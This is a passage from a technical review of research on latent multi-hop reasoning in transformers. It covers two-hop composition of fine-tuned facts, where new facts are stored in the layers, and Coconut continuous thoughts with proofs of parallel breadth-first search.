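| 4 | 80,000 (16%) | 2,000,000 (12.5%) | 100,000 | 5 |

On the large set, each extra hop multiplies the data needed by 10. Yao and colleagues call this growth exponential, which fits the figures, though three points and widely spaced training sizes can't establish the exact curve. The number of possible questions grows faster, by a factor of 20 per hop, so the share needed for training shrinks with each hop. Four-hop accuracy was 6.3 per cent with half of the training set and 100 per cent with all of it.

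The number of possible combinations seems to matter more than the length of the chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the same amount of data as two-hop ones.

The model that had learned four-hop questions from the large set looked up the people in order. The researchers replaced its states at the last token with states from a question that differed in only one person along the chain. Changing the first person had the most effect in the first layer, changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and changing later people mattered in still deeper layers. This fits the table, where each extra hop needed one more layer.

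Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L for k hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits per number, d is the length of the hidden state and H is the number of attention heads. The proof compares how many different functions a chain of relations can express with how much information about those relations can reach the end of the question. It assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on which person the question names, and the bound holds for the worst possible set of relations. The bound grows in proportion to k, but very slowly. For a GPT-2 with vectors of 768 numbers, 12 heads and 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula would not rule out answering four-hop questions with one layer. The evidence that short chains need more layers comes from the experiments.

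Training on a curriculum that starts with two-hop questions and then adds longer ones reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000. The model also saw 132,000 shorter questions, but the total was still less than an eighth of the original. Mixing in the same shorter questions from the start helped only modestly. The curriculum lets the model learn the early lookups in its lower layers and then build on them, instead of having to learn the whole chain at once.

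On the large set, a pretrained GPT-2 that was then fine-tuned needed the same tenfold and hundredfold increases in data as the models trained from scratch. Yao and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with those models, because the pretrained version represents word positions differently.

### When a shortcut wins

Varied order alone cannot explain the shortcut, because Brinkmann's connections and Ye's sentences were shuffled too. The more likely reason is that a model could solve many of the arithmetic problems just by adding up signed numbers, without working out which equation came first. No similar sum over the connections in a tree would reveal the next node. Brinkmann's model did learn a crude rule about dead ends, but it relied on that rule mainly where climbing the tree was not enough.

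If this is right, training on shuffled problems in which most equations subtract the variable should make the model much less likely to learn the shortcut and more likely to compute step by step. Fixing the order of the equations instead helps by making the correct method easier to learn.

Too few layers can prevent a model from computing step by step, but adding layers does not make it do so. When Lin and colleagues doubled their model from 12 layers to 24 and again trained it from scratch on varied orders, its accuracy did not improve.

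More data has a clearer effect, though Lin and colleagues tested this only on a 24-layer GPT-2 that started from pretrained weights. With the usual training set, it scored 8 per cent on randomly ordered five-step problems where all four later equations subtracted the variable. Doubling the number of different problems raised this to 26 per cent, and using 500,000 different five-step problems raised it to 44 per cent. They consider the improvement slight and say it applies only to lengths the model has trained on. But 44 per cent is about ten times the rate expected from guessing, and a model that only added up the signed numbers could not achieve it.

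A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned without the extra data, scored 61 per cent on the same kind of problem. It differs from the GPT-2 models in size, design and pretraining, so it is not possible to tell from this result which of these helped.

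## Fine-tuning large models on invented facts

A large pretrained model already knows many facts about real people and places, so researchers who want to control what it knows have to teach it new facts. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models learned the facts but could not combine two of them without writing out the steps. In a later experiment, Llama could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

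The invented facts come in 693 triplets, each made up of a person, their spouse and the spouse's birth city. The names are ordinary words. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born, so Hay is the bridge entity.

For 450 of the triplets, the training data includes the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered both directly and with a chain of thought. For the other 243, it includes only the single facts, and the researchers test the model on the two-hop questions. They use 30 wordings of each fact so that the model learns the fact itself and not just one sentence. The two-hop examples also have 30 wordings each, so there are 41,580 question-answer pairs for the 1,386 single facts and 27,000 for the two-hop examples, for a total of 68,580.

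The model cannot have memorised the answer during pretraining, because the researchers invented Russ's marriage. For a held-out triplet, no fine-tuning example mentions Russ and Showing together. A correct answer would therefore be much better evidence of reasoning than the answer "Yoko Ono" is for the "Imagine" question.

After fine-tuning, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and answered the held-out two-hop questions well when they could write out a chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, their accuracy was no better than chance.

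Accuracy could miss a weak ability to reason, so Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. They compared it with the loss after shuffling the answers among the questions, and the two were about the same. If the model had given Showing even a slightly higher probability when asked about Russ than for other questions, the loss would have been lower for the correct answers than for the shuffled ones.

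Llama still answered at chance without a chain of thought when the researchers left the chain-of-thought examples out of its training, and also when they trained it on single facts alone. This suggests that the models did not fail merely because those examples had taught them to depend on writing out their reasoning. Zhang and Chen found in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) that models trained from scratch fail in a similar way.

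### Two attempts to repair the failure

Llama may have failed because it had stored Hay's birthplace in a lower layer than Russ's marriage. Balesni and colleagues therefore restricted which layers training on each kind of fact could change, so that the marriages were stored in lower layers than the birthplaces. The model still could not answer the two-hop questions.

Another possibility was that the model never identified Hay while processing the question. To encourage this, they added a second term to the training objective:

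total loss = language-modelling loss + c × auxiliary loss

The auxiliary loss is high when the hidden state at layer 10 does not represent the bridge entity, and c sets its weight. The researchers tried two versions. One used the logit lens and rewarded the model for giving "Hay" a high probability at that layer. The other rewarded it for making the hidden state point in the same direction as the embedding of "Hay", the vector the model starts from when it reads that name. The second version is more interesting because the birthplace lookup normally starts from Hay as an input.

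Neither version helped. The auxiliary loss fell to zero on the training questions, but the bridge entity was hardly detectable on the held-out ones. Balesni and colleagues describe a logit-lens loss of 10, or a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for the right name, as close to chance. The model had apparently memorised which name to represent for each training question.

The result is hard to interpret because the researchers wanted to know whether the model could complete the second hop once it had identified Hay, and on the test questions it never did. They also point out that the auxiliary loss rewards the model for representing Hay, not for using Hay to look up anything else.

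### Facts in the same document or prompt

Llama did better when the two facts about a triplet always appeared in the same training document, with the marriage fact first. In this setup, it answered some held-out two-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought.

The improvement could come from a shortcut. If Russ and Showing appear in the same document, the model can learn to associate them directly, which Balesni and colleagues suggest as a likely reason. Adding details about the couple's heights and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples reduced accuracy to about 5 per cent. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss remained slightly better than chance.

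A reader who repeated the test with three other couples got about 25 per cent with one random seed. But each document in that test mentions four cities, so a model that had only learned which cities appeared with Russ could also get 25 per cent by picking one of them at random. The researchers have agreed that they should have compared their results with such guessing. A better test would compare how often the model chose Showing with how often it chose each of the other three cities. If it chose Showing much more often, it would probably be following the link through Hay.

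The model also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt listed the facts for eleven triplets in random order and asked about one of them. Here the model can find both facts by attending to the prompt, so it doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights. Greenblatt's later tests with tables of facts showed the same advantage in a much stronger model.

### Joining an invented fact to a real one

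Another experiment, in which only the first fact was invented, changed the paper's conclusion. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, is Scala. They then asked it what year her favourite programming language was released. To answer, the model had to combine the new fact about Nadia with Scala's release year, which it had already learned.

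They made 17 small datasets like this, each with about 20 invented facts, and tested 63 kinds of two-hop question. The model recalled over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. Without a chain of thought, it answered roughly 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with almost none when both facts were invented. If it could recall the real fact in every case it got right, it combined the two facts in about 30 per cent of the cases where it could recall the real one.

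The claim by Balesni and colleagues that no shortcut could produce this result is a little too strong. In one of their examples, Nadia Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. A model might guess Finland from her name and then recall a fact about the country without using what it had just learned. This shortcut can't explain success on questions about programming languages, though.

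The identity-bridge experiments by Lin and colleagues raise a more general objection. They showed that a simple model can directly associate two entities that never appear together in training. A model that learns Nadia likes Scala might similarly become more likely to associate her with everything connected to Scala, including its creator. The model would still have to connect Nadia with Scala, but it might not retrieve Scala as a separate step.

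The first version of the paper, from November 2024, was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, and its subtitle stated that models trained on A→B and B→C "fail to learn A→C". The revised version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, describes models as "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning, but still reports complete failure when the model learns both facts separately through fine-tuning. The original conclusion was right about the experiment but too broad as a claim about language models, and anyone who used it to argue that models must write down their reasoning would have been overconfident.

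The training settings also differed between the two experiments. For the fully invented facts, training made one pass over the data, which included many wordings of each fact. For facts like Nadia's, it made 20 passes over a single wording of each, with a learning rate less than a tenth as large. Balesni and colleagues report from preliminary tests that these differences do not explain the gap in accuracy.

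### Where a pretrained model stores a new fact

Balesni and colleagues based the mixed experiment on a design from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024). That study also examines the model's internals and tests new facts in both positions.

When the new fact comes first in the reasoning chain, the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and the model must then identify the language spoken in his city. When the new fact comes second, the model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, and the model must then name the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple. Tokyo is the bridge entity in both cases.

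Feng and colleagues measured success by the correct answer's rank among all the possible answers, ordered by the probability the model gave them. A rank of 0 means the correct answer was the most probable, and before fine-tuning the average rank was a little over 9. Their main model, OLMo-7B, learned to join new facts in both positions.

To find out which parts of the model were responsible, they compared it before and after fine-tuning. For each attention head or MLP, they calculated

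informative score = R(only this component has its new weights) − R(original model)

Here R measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer, for instance by its log probability. A high score means that changes in that component help the model answer the two-hop question, even if every other component stays unchanged. A separate score identifies components that use their old weights to turn the new information into the answer. The researchers estimated these scores with a linear approximation.

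When the new fact came first, the important changes were in early and middle MLPs at the tokens of John Doe's name. Late layers at the last token then used this information to produce "Japanese". When the new fact came second, the important changes were in the late layers at the last token. Researchers have found the same order in pretrained models that had no extra training.

Feng and colleagues tested this by freezing some of the model's 32 layers, so that fine-tuning on the new fact could change only the others. The table shows the average rank of the correct answer to the two-hop question.

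| Layers frozen | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the single facts perfectly unless all the layers were frozen. It could therefore store John Doe's city in either the early or the late layers, but the location determined how it could use the fact. With the last eight layers frozen, the model still connected John Doe to "Japanese", so the second step could rely on late layers that fine-tuning had not changed. Freezing the early layers improved the results for new facts in second position, perhaps because it forced more of the new information into the late layers.

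In ordinary fine-tuning, the model stores a new fact in both places. The researchers point out that the training sentence doesn't indicate which position the fact will later occupy, so it makes sense for the changes to spread through the layers. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2026) supports this. It moves selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one and finds that the model can retrieve a new fact in two ways, by adding the information while it processes the name or by recalling it at the last token. Sometimes one way is enough, and sometimes the model needs both.

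If Llama stores facts in the same way, it should have a copy of the fact about Russ's marriage in its early layers and a copy of the fact about Hay's birthplace in its late ones. The facts would then already be in the right order, which would explain why forcing them into that order did not help, and the failure would need another cause. But Feng and colleagues traced where new facts are stored in OLMo-7B, not in Llama. Joining facts often worked only at certain learning rates, so they focused on the rates at which it worked most reliably. Nobody has checked where Llama stored the facts about Russ and Hay.

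### What pretraining might teach

A new fact about John Doe is useful only if the rest of the model can retrieve it in the right form. Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns to do this during pretraining, when it trains on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. Suppose it has learned that someone lives in Tokyo and later trains on a statement that people in that person's city speak Japanese. It could memorise the statement, but it could also learn to retrieve the city and use it to predict the language. If it learns that method, it can apply it to other people.

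If this explanation is right, the order of the training data should matter. To test this, the researchers paired cities with animals, such as Tokyo with a tiger, and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the ...". They trained the model on many such pairs of statements, then taught it "dax" facts about new people and tested whether it could infer the matching "wug" statements.

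The model did this well if the original "dax" facts came before their consequences, or if the two were mixed together. It did much worse if the consequences came first, even though it had learned the same statements. It still improved slightly in that case, which suggests that it has some other way of making the connection.

In a second test, Feng and colleagues tried to move the learned method from one model to another. They first trained a model on the "dax" facts, giving weights W_F, and then on their consequences, giving W_F,Impl. The difference between the two sets of weights should include what the model learned about getting from a city to its animal. They added this difference to a model that had learned different cities for the same people:

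W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F)

The new model mostly named the animals that matched the new cities. If the difference contained only memorised answers, it should have named those that matched the old cities. The average rank of the new correct answers improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 for a control that used weights from a model trained on the consequences alone. The old answers also became more likely, so the model had memorised some of them.

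This is good evidence that a model can learn a reusable second step from examples of composition. It is less clear how much of this happens in ordinary pretraining, because the experiment simulated pretraining with a small amount of artificial text.

The result also helps explain a finding by Karmim and colleagues that might seem to contradict it. They found that training on composed facts helped with some invented people but never with those who had not appeared in composed text. But the friends and enemies of those people had not appeared there either. In the "dax" experiment, the people in the test were new, while the cities that served as bridge entities had already appeared in compositions. The model may need practice with the bridge entity rather than with the person named in the question. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether a model could get enough of this practice from natural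 documents that happen to mention related facts together.

### New facts or unfamiliar bridge entities

Fine-tuned facts might be harder to combine because fine-tuning changes a model less deeply than pretraining. Jain, Kirk and colleagues provided early support for this idea in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), where they concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over existing mechanisms, which remain largely intact. But they studied artificial procedures. In later work on facts, Feng and colleagues found useful changes in early as well as late layers.

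The mixed experiments are also hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuned facts are too shallow to use. The models learned the facts about Nadia and John Doe's job as mayor through fine-tuning, yet they could combine each with real facts. Balesni and colleagues add that a model that has learned that A is B often can't answer when asked what B is, whether it learned the fact in pretraining or fine-tuning.

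These results suggest a mismatch like the one Lin and colleagues tried to correct with the identity bridge. The model learns "Hay" as an output from one fact and as an input from the other, and the two representations may not match. Writing out "Hay" avoids the problem because the name then becomes an ordinary input.

This would fit the contrast between the experiments if pretraining had already connected the two forms for Tokyo and Scala. Tokyo appears in many pretraining sentences, both as the answer to a question and as the starting point for another fact, while Hay, as a person, appears in only two facts. Balesni and colleagues do not fully explain why the mixed case works, but the familiarity of the bridge entity is at least as good an explanation as the source of the facts. The two explanations make the same predictions here, because the main experiment used two new facts and an invented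 person as the bridge, while the mixed experiments used one old fact and a real bridge.

Teaching a model two new facts about a familiar bridge entity would help distinguish between the possible causes of the earlier failure. For example, researchers could teach it that Nadia's favourite language is Scala and, in other documents, that Scala's mascot is a heron. If the model could then name the mascot of Nadia's favourite language, the unfamiliar bridge would be the more likely cause. The "dax" experiment comes close, since the model learned new facts about both people and cities, but it learned the cities' animals from examples that already required composition.

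*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, from August 2026, measures the mismatch directly, though its main model is an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained from scratch, not a fine-tuned language model. The training data came from the same kind of symbolic graph that Wang and colleagues used. When the model processes a two-hop question, its hidden state after layer 5 represents the bridge entity. The researchers compared this state with the one after layer 1 when the model reads that entity as an input. The average cosine similarity was −0.003, so the two were essentially unrelated.

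That doesn't prove that the mismatch causes the failure. The same model could still join linked facts, because its upper layers had learned from two-hop training to use the bridge entity in its layer-5 form. It failed when the second fact had appeared only by itself in training. For a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer, and the upper layers only had to pass it on. A single matrix could predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers had another lookup to do.

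They then trained the upper layers on the isolated facts again, this time giving them hidden states for the entity and relation instead of words. The model became substantially better at using those facts in second position, without seeing any new two-hop examples. Whereas Balesni and colleagues had tried to make the lower layers produce a better representation of Hay, this experiment taught the upper layers to look up facts from the representation they already received. It shows more convincingly that the lookup itself was missing.

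Running the same four layers twice also helped, as in other looped models. The similarity between the two forms of the bridge entity rose to 0.81. Accuracy reached 97 per cent when only the second fact was isolated and 84 per cent when both were. On natural-language questions made from Wikidata facts, the corresponding accuracies were 79 and 66 per cent.

These results cannot fully explain what happens in a pretrained model. In the small transformer, a new second fact failed even though every entity also took part in composed training examples through other facts. OLMo could use its new fact about the mayor of Tokyo as the second step without any such repair. The most obvious difference is that OLMo stored the fact in its late layers as well as its early ones. Pretraining may have given those layers a general way of looking up facts about cities, which fine-tuning could extend to one more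 fact. If so, the small model shows what can go wrong when the upper layers lack such a method, but some fine-tuned models may have one.

Pretraining doesn't make every fact usable either. Balesni and colleagues tested 19 large models on real two-hop questions for which the models knew both facts. Without a chain of thought, many models scored zero on most types of question. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) teaches a model an arbitrary association, such as Paris with a crab, and tests whether the model extends it to another city, such as Munich. It finds that the model uses some known facts for this kind of inference but only recalls others. The best predictor of success was how easily a linear method could read the fact from the model before fine-tuning, ahead of whether the model could recall the fact.

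## Continuous thoughts and the case for parallel search

When a model reasons in text, it has to settle on one word at each step, drop the alternatives, and feed that word back in at the first layer. Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought) avoids this choice by feeding back the hidden state itself, which is called a continuous thought. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and reported that one continuous thought could hold several possible next steps at once.

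### How Coconut works

In Coconut, a marker at the end of the question starts the latent reasoning, and the inputs then continue as

e(x₁), ..., e(xₙ), hₙ, hₙ₊₁, hₙ₊₂, ...

Here e(x) is the vector for token x, and each h is the final hidden state from the previous position. A second marker ends the latent reasoning, and the model goes back to producing words. Hao and colleagues tried using a classifier to determine when to stop, but they used a fixed number of thoughts because it worked about as well.

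No training example specifies what a thought should contain, so the model learns this indirectly, through a staged curriculum. It first trains on solutions with every step written out. At stage k, continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps, with one thought per step for logic questions and two per step for mathematics. The model is scored only on the remaining text. For a three-step logic question, the model produces one thought and two written steps before the answer in the first stage, and three thoughts before the answer in the third.

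Because the model never picks a token during the latent steps, gradients from the loss on the later text can flow back through every thought. Training therefore shapes each thought to help the model predict what follows, and the thought need not be a compressed copy of the sentence it replaced. However, training is slow because each thought depends on the one before, and n thoughts require n + 1 sequential passes.

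### ProsQA

Hao and colleagues created a set of logic questions called ProsQA to test planning. One gives a shuffled list of statements about invented categories and asks, "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" The answer is lempus, because Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus.

Finding that path requires some search. Tom is also a dumpus, which leads nowhere. Every terpus is a fompus, a gerpus, a brimpus and a lorpus, and a model that writes its steps must choose one of the four before following any of them. Choosing "fompus" leads to "yerpus" and then a dead end.

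Each question is a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way links, in which a path leads from the name to only one of two candidate answers. Guessing would therefore score 50 per cent. The graph generator grows two families of nodes and keeps them about the same size, so that a model cannot use size as a shortcut. An average graph has 23 nodes and 36 links, and the shortest solution averages 3.8 steps.

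The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 in several ways and compared the results on ProsQA, on an easier logic test called ProntoQA, and on GSM8k, a set of school math problems. Two of the versions kept the curriculum; one put nothing in place of the removed steps, and the other replaced them with filler called pause tokens.

| Training method | ProsQA | ProntoQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 77.5% | 98.8% | 42.9% |
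| Answer only | 76.7% | 93.8% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 99.8% | 34.1% |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 76.1% | 52.4% | 14.4% |
| Curriculum with nothing in place of the steps | 95.5% | 99.9% | 21.6% |
| Curriculum with pause tokens | 96.6% | 100.0% | 24.1% |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat written steps by almost 20 points and took about a third of the time per question. But the curriculum produced nearly all of the accuracy gain even without continuous thoughts. GPT-2 has 12 layers and the average question needs fewer than four steps, so after training on the curriculum the model may be able to find the answer in a single pass. Hao and colleagues themselves suggest that computing capacity may not limit models on the two logic tests. The high ProsQA score is therefore weak evidence that the thoughts carry out a search.

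On GSM8k, Coconut scored 10 points higher than a model trained on the same curriculum with pause tokens, so passing on the hidden state helped more than extra positions did. Written steps still worked better than either.

### Evidence of several branches in one thought

The evidence for parallel search comes from what the model would write after each thought. Hao and colleagues ended the latent reasoning early, forcing the model to continue in words, and measured the probability of each category it might name next.

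In the main example, Alex belongs to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one continuous thought, Coconut gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reachable from "grimpus". A greedy search would have continued from "lempus". The model trained on written steps got stuck on the same question and invented a link between categories. Coconut also ended at the wrong category when it had only one thought, but it found the correct path with two.

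The researchers then added up the probabilities of the top one, two and three candidates for every test question. The second and third candidates often had a substantial share after the first thought, but the probability was more concentrated after the second thought. The model also judged categories near the end of a branch more accurately than those further back. This may explain why postponing the choice helps, since a wrong branch is easier to recognise when little of it is left to explore.

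These readings fit a breadth-first search, which explores every node one link away, then every node two links away, and so on. They also fit a simpler account, in which the model has not settled on an answer after the first thought and computes it again in the next pass. Every pass can attend to the whole question, so the second thought might reach "rorpus" without using any information about "grimpus" from the first. Deciding between these accounts requires changing or removing the thoughts. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed them, accuracy barely changed in fine-tuned models but fell sharply in models trained from scratch.

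### How a transformer could search in parallel

A transformer can in principle use continuous thoughts to run a breadth-first search, whether or not GPT-2 learned to do so. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Reasoning by Superposition* by working out the weights of a two-layer transformer that runs one. The transformer's task is a simplified version of ProsQA. The prompt lists the links of a graph, a starting node called the root and two candidate nodes, and the model has to identify which candidate is reachable from the root.

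Each link takes up three tokens in the prompt: the node it leaves, the node it enters, and a marker that closes the link. Every vector in the model has a main part, two storage areas, and some entries that encode its position.

In the first layer, each marker attends to the two tokens before it and copies them into its storage areas, so a single position holds the whole link.

In the second layer, the current thought attends to the markers. The attention score depends on the inner product between the thought and the vector of the link's source node. This product is positive if the thought already contains that node and zero otherwise. The thought therefore attends to links from nodes it has already reached, and attention adds the nodes at the other end of those links.

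Attention never gives any position a weight of exactly zero, so traces of the wrong nodes get in as well, and the right ones end up with unequal weights. The MLP removes every node whose weight is below a small threshold and gives the rest the same weight. Rescaling the vector to length one then gives

thoughtₖ = (1 / √|Vₖ|) × (sum of u(v) over all nodes v in Vₖ)

Here Vₖ is the set of nodes within k links of the root, |Vₖ| is the number of nodes in that set, and u(v) is the vector of node v. The proof is by induction. The formula holds at the start, when the thought is the root's vector. If it holds after k steps, the second layer adds every node one link further on, so it also holds after k + 1 steps.

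Suppose the root r has links to a and b, a has a link to c, and b has a link to d. A separate node, x, has no path from the root. The thoughts are

thought₀ = r
thought₁ = (r + a + b) / √3
thought₂ = (r + a + b + c + d) / √5

To get from thought₁ to thought₂, the model gives each of the four links a quarter of its attention, because all four start at nodes it has already reached. Just before the MLP, a and b have weights of about 0.72, r has 0.58, and c and d have 0.14. The MLP makes these five weights equal. The node vectors are orthogonal, so thought₂ has an inner product of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with c and 0 with x. A written chain of the same length would have followed either a to c or b to d.

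To answer, the model adds the last thought to the vectors of the two candidates. If the candidates are c and x, c gets twice the weight of x because c is also in the thought. The nodes r, a, b and d are only in the thought, so they cannot outscore c either.

### What the theorem proves

The diameter D of a graph is the largest number of links needed to get from any node to any other node reachable from it, so D is always smaller than the number of nodes, n. Zhu and colleagues prove that one fixed set of weights solves the task for every directed graph up to a chosen size, using D continuous thoughts. Merrill and Sabharwal's method, the best known for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps, needs O(n²) steps, which means the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the square of n.

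This comparison covers only the best methods known so far. Nobody has shown that written reasoning needs close to n² steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave a lower bound to future work. The correct path is no longer than D steps, so the extra written steps come from searching for it. A model that can look ahead within its layers, as Brinkmann's tree-climbing transformer does, can write only the path, provided the graph isn't too deep for it.

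The theorem also assumes that the node vectors are orthonormal, meaning each has length one and is at right angles to all the others. A vocabulary of V tokens then needs at least V dimensions, and the storage areas need as many again, so the model's width grows in proportion to its vocabulary. A width of 768 is plenty for the 40 tokens that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used, but far too small for GPT-2's normal vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the storage areas could share a smaller space in practice if their directions were nearly at right angles, but the theorem does not cover that case.

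The proof also assumes a maximum input length and an MLP with a sharp cut-off that ordinary networks only approximate. More importantly, it shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them.

### The two-layer model trained from scratch

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from random weights on ProsQA questions that take three or four steps to solve. They gave each node its own token and changed the curriculum. At stage i, the model produces i continuous thoughts and then predicts the i-th node on the correct path, so it never trains on writing out a whole solution.

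The model answered almost every question correctly. Two-layer models scored about 75 per cent, whether they wrote out their steps or gave the answer directly. A 12-layer model that wrote out its steps reached only 83 per cent.

This result is better evidence than the GPT-2 scores that the continuous thoughts help, because a two-layer model has little room to work out three or four steps in one pass. But the comparison doesn't include a two-layer model trained with the curriculum and without the thoughts, so part of the gain could still come from the curriculum.

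Measurements inside the model showed the main parts of the construction. In the first layer, the marker for each link attended almost entirely to the two nodes it joins. The table shows how much attention the average link received in the second layer while the model produced each thought. Scores are summed over eight attention heads, so they can exceed 1. Each of the last two rows covers part of the row above it.

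| Kind of link | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a node not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Leaves any node already reached | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Leaves a node on the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Lies on the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The frontier consists of the nodes that the search has just reached. As the theory predicts, links from unreached nodes got very little attention at first. The gap had narrowed by the fourth thought, when they got 0.12, compared with 0.29 for links from reached nodes.

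Unlike the construction, which gives equal weight to all the nodes it has reached, the trained model gives more weight to the frontier and the most to the correct path. By the fourth thought, a link on the correct path received nearly four times as much attention as the average frontier link. The inner products between the thoughts and the node vectors follow the same order, with unreached nodes lowest and nodes on the correct path highest. The model seems to keep several branches open while giving more weight to the one that leads to the answer.

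Zhu and colleagues tested whether the thoughts lean towards the correct path because the curriculum's target is always the next node on that path. They trained a variant in which the target at stage i is a random node exactly i links from the root. That model was also nearly perfect, and its thoughts still leaned towards the correct path. They do not explain why. The final stage of training still rewards the right answer, and the prompt names both candidates before the first thought, so the model might learn to favour nodes that lead to one of them.

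The original version is just as puzzling, since its training shows only one path and yet its thoughts give weight to the other branches.

### Why training on one path keeps the others open

In a second paper, *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) addressed this puzzle by studying how gradient descent changes a simplified version of the second layer. Their explanation depends on a single number, μ, which they call the index-matching logit. It measures how strongly a thought attends to links that leave the nodes it contains.

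Suppose the current thought contains R nodes with equal weights. In the simplified model, the weight of node v in the next thought is

weight(v) = (1 / √R) × (old(v) + μ × in(v))

Here old(v) is 1 if the thought already contains v and 0 otherwise, and in(v) counts the links that enter v from nodes in the thought. If μ is zero, the search does not advance. With any positive μ, the next thought contains every node one link further on and no unreachable ones.

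Training applies softmax to these weights and rewards the model for giving a high probability to the next node on the demonstrated path. Zhu and colleagues show that μ then changes at a rate proportional to

in(next node on the path) − average of in(v)

where the average is weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives to the nodes. When μ is small, the average is usually low and μ rises. A larger μ shifts probability towards nodes with many incoming links, which raises the average. Once the average matches the value for the demonstrated node, μ stops changing.

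Suppose we add a link from b to c in the earlier graph, and the demonstrated path goes from r through b to d. After the first thought, two links lead to c and one leads to d. Raising μ makes d more probable relative to nodes with no incoming links, but it helps c even more, so beyond some point it makes d less probable overall. The formula puts that point at μ ≈ 0.89, where c has a probability of about 21 per cent and d about 13 per cent. Both branches remain candidates, although training on this graph only ever demonstrates d. At μ = 10, c would be more than 300 times as probable as d, and the correct branch would have almost no probability because of an irrelevant difference in the number of links.

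This balance exists whenever some other node has more incoming links than the demonstrated one. If the demonstrated node has the most, or ties for the most, μ keeps growing. This can be harmless, as in the original graph, where c and d each have one incoming link and so stay equally probable however large μ becomes.

A model that writes out its steps has to choose between c and d, which requires looking ahead to see where each one leads. A model with continuous thoughts can postpone the choice, so it only needs to learn the much easier rule of adding whatever is one link away.

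Zhu and colleagues also analysed a loss that rewards the total probability of all the nodes reachable by the next step. Under this loss, μ grows without limit. The loss depends only on the total, so the model can satisfy it by giving nearly all the probability to one well-connected node instead of keeping more branches open. Both papers use the name Coconut-BFS, but the earlier variant uses random frontier nodes as targets. That penalises the model for giving low probability to any frontier node, so the unlimited-growth result does not apply to it.

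When the model finally chooses between the two candidates, training provably strengthens two signals in a fixed proportion. One raises the scores of nodes in the final thought, and the other raises the scores of the two candidates. Only the correct answer receives both, and its probability approaches 1. This also holds for new graphs, as long as no other node in the thought outweighs the correct answer by more than in training.

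To test the theory, they trained the full two-layer model again with shuffled node labels, and it reached 96.2 per cent accuracy. As a proxy for μ, they tracked the gap in attention scores (before softmax) between frontier links and all other links. In the first stage, the gap rose for about 125 passes through the data and then levelled off near 60. With a version of the loss that rewards all reachable nodes, it kept rising to much higher values. The second stage needed far fewer passes. The model could then expand a third and fourth thought, although it had trained with no more than two, suggesting that it had learned a general rule for taking one more step.

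The levelling-off matches the prediction, but the gap measures how sharply the model separates frontier links from the rest, while keeping several branches open depends on how evenly it treats the frontier links. The analysis also leaves softmax out of the attention step, takes the first layer's copying as already learned, and assumes that the previous thought holds all the reachable nodes in equal amounts. It considers one graph at a time, with its labels shuffled. It starts from μ = 0, before the model has learned anything about choosing the next node, so it does not describe the pretrained GPT-2 in which Hao and colleagues first reported seeing several branches.

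## The same method applied to pretrained and untrained models

The evidence that one continuous thought can hold several branches comes from a pretrained GPT-2 that Hao and colleagues fine-tuned and a two-layer transformer that Zhu and colleagues trained from random weights. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained both kinds of model with Coconut on versions of ProsQA, used the output matrix to decode the thoughts, and tested how well each model did without the thoughts.

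### Fine-tuned models without their thoughts

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and three models from SmolLM2, a family of small open models. They tested the models with the thoughts left out of the input, checking only whether the model gave the right candidate answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

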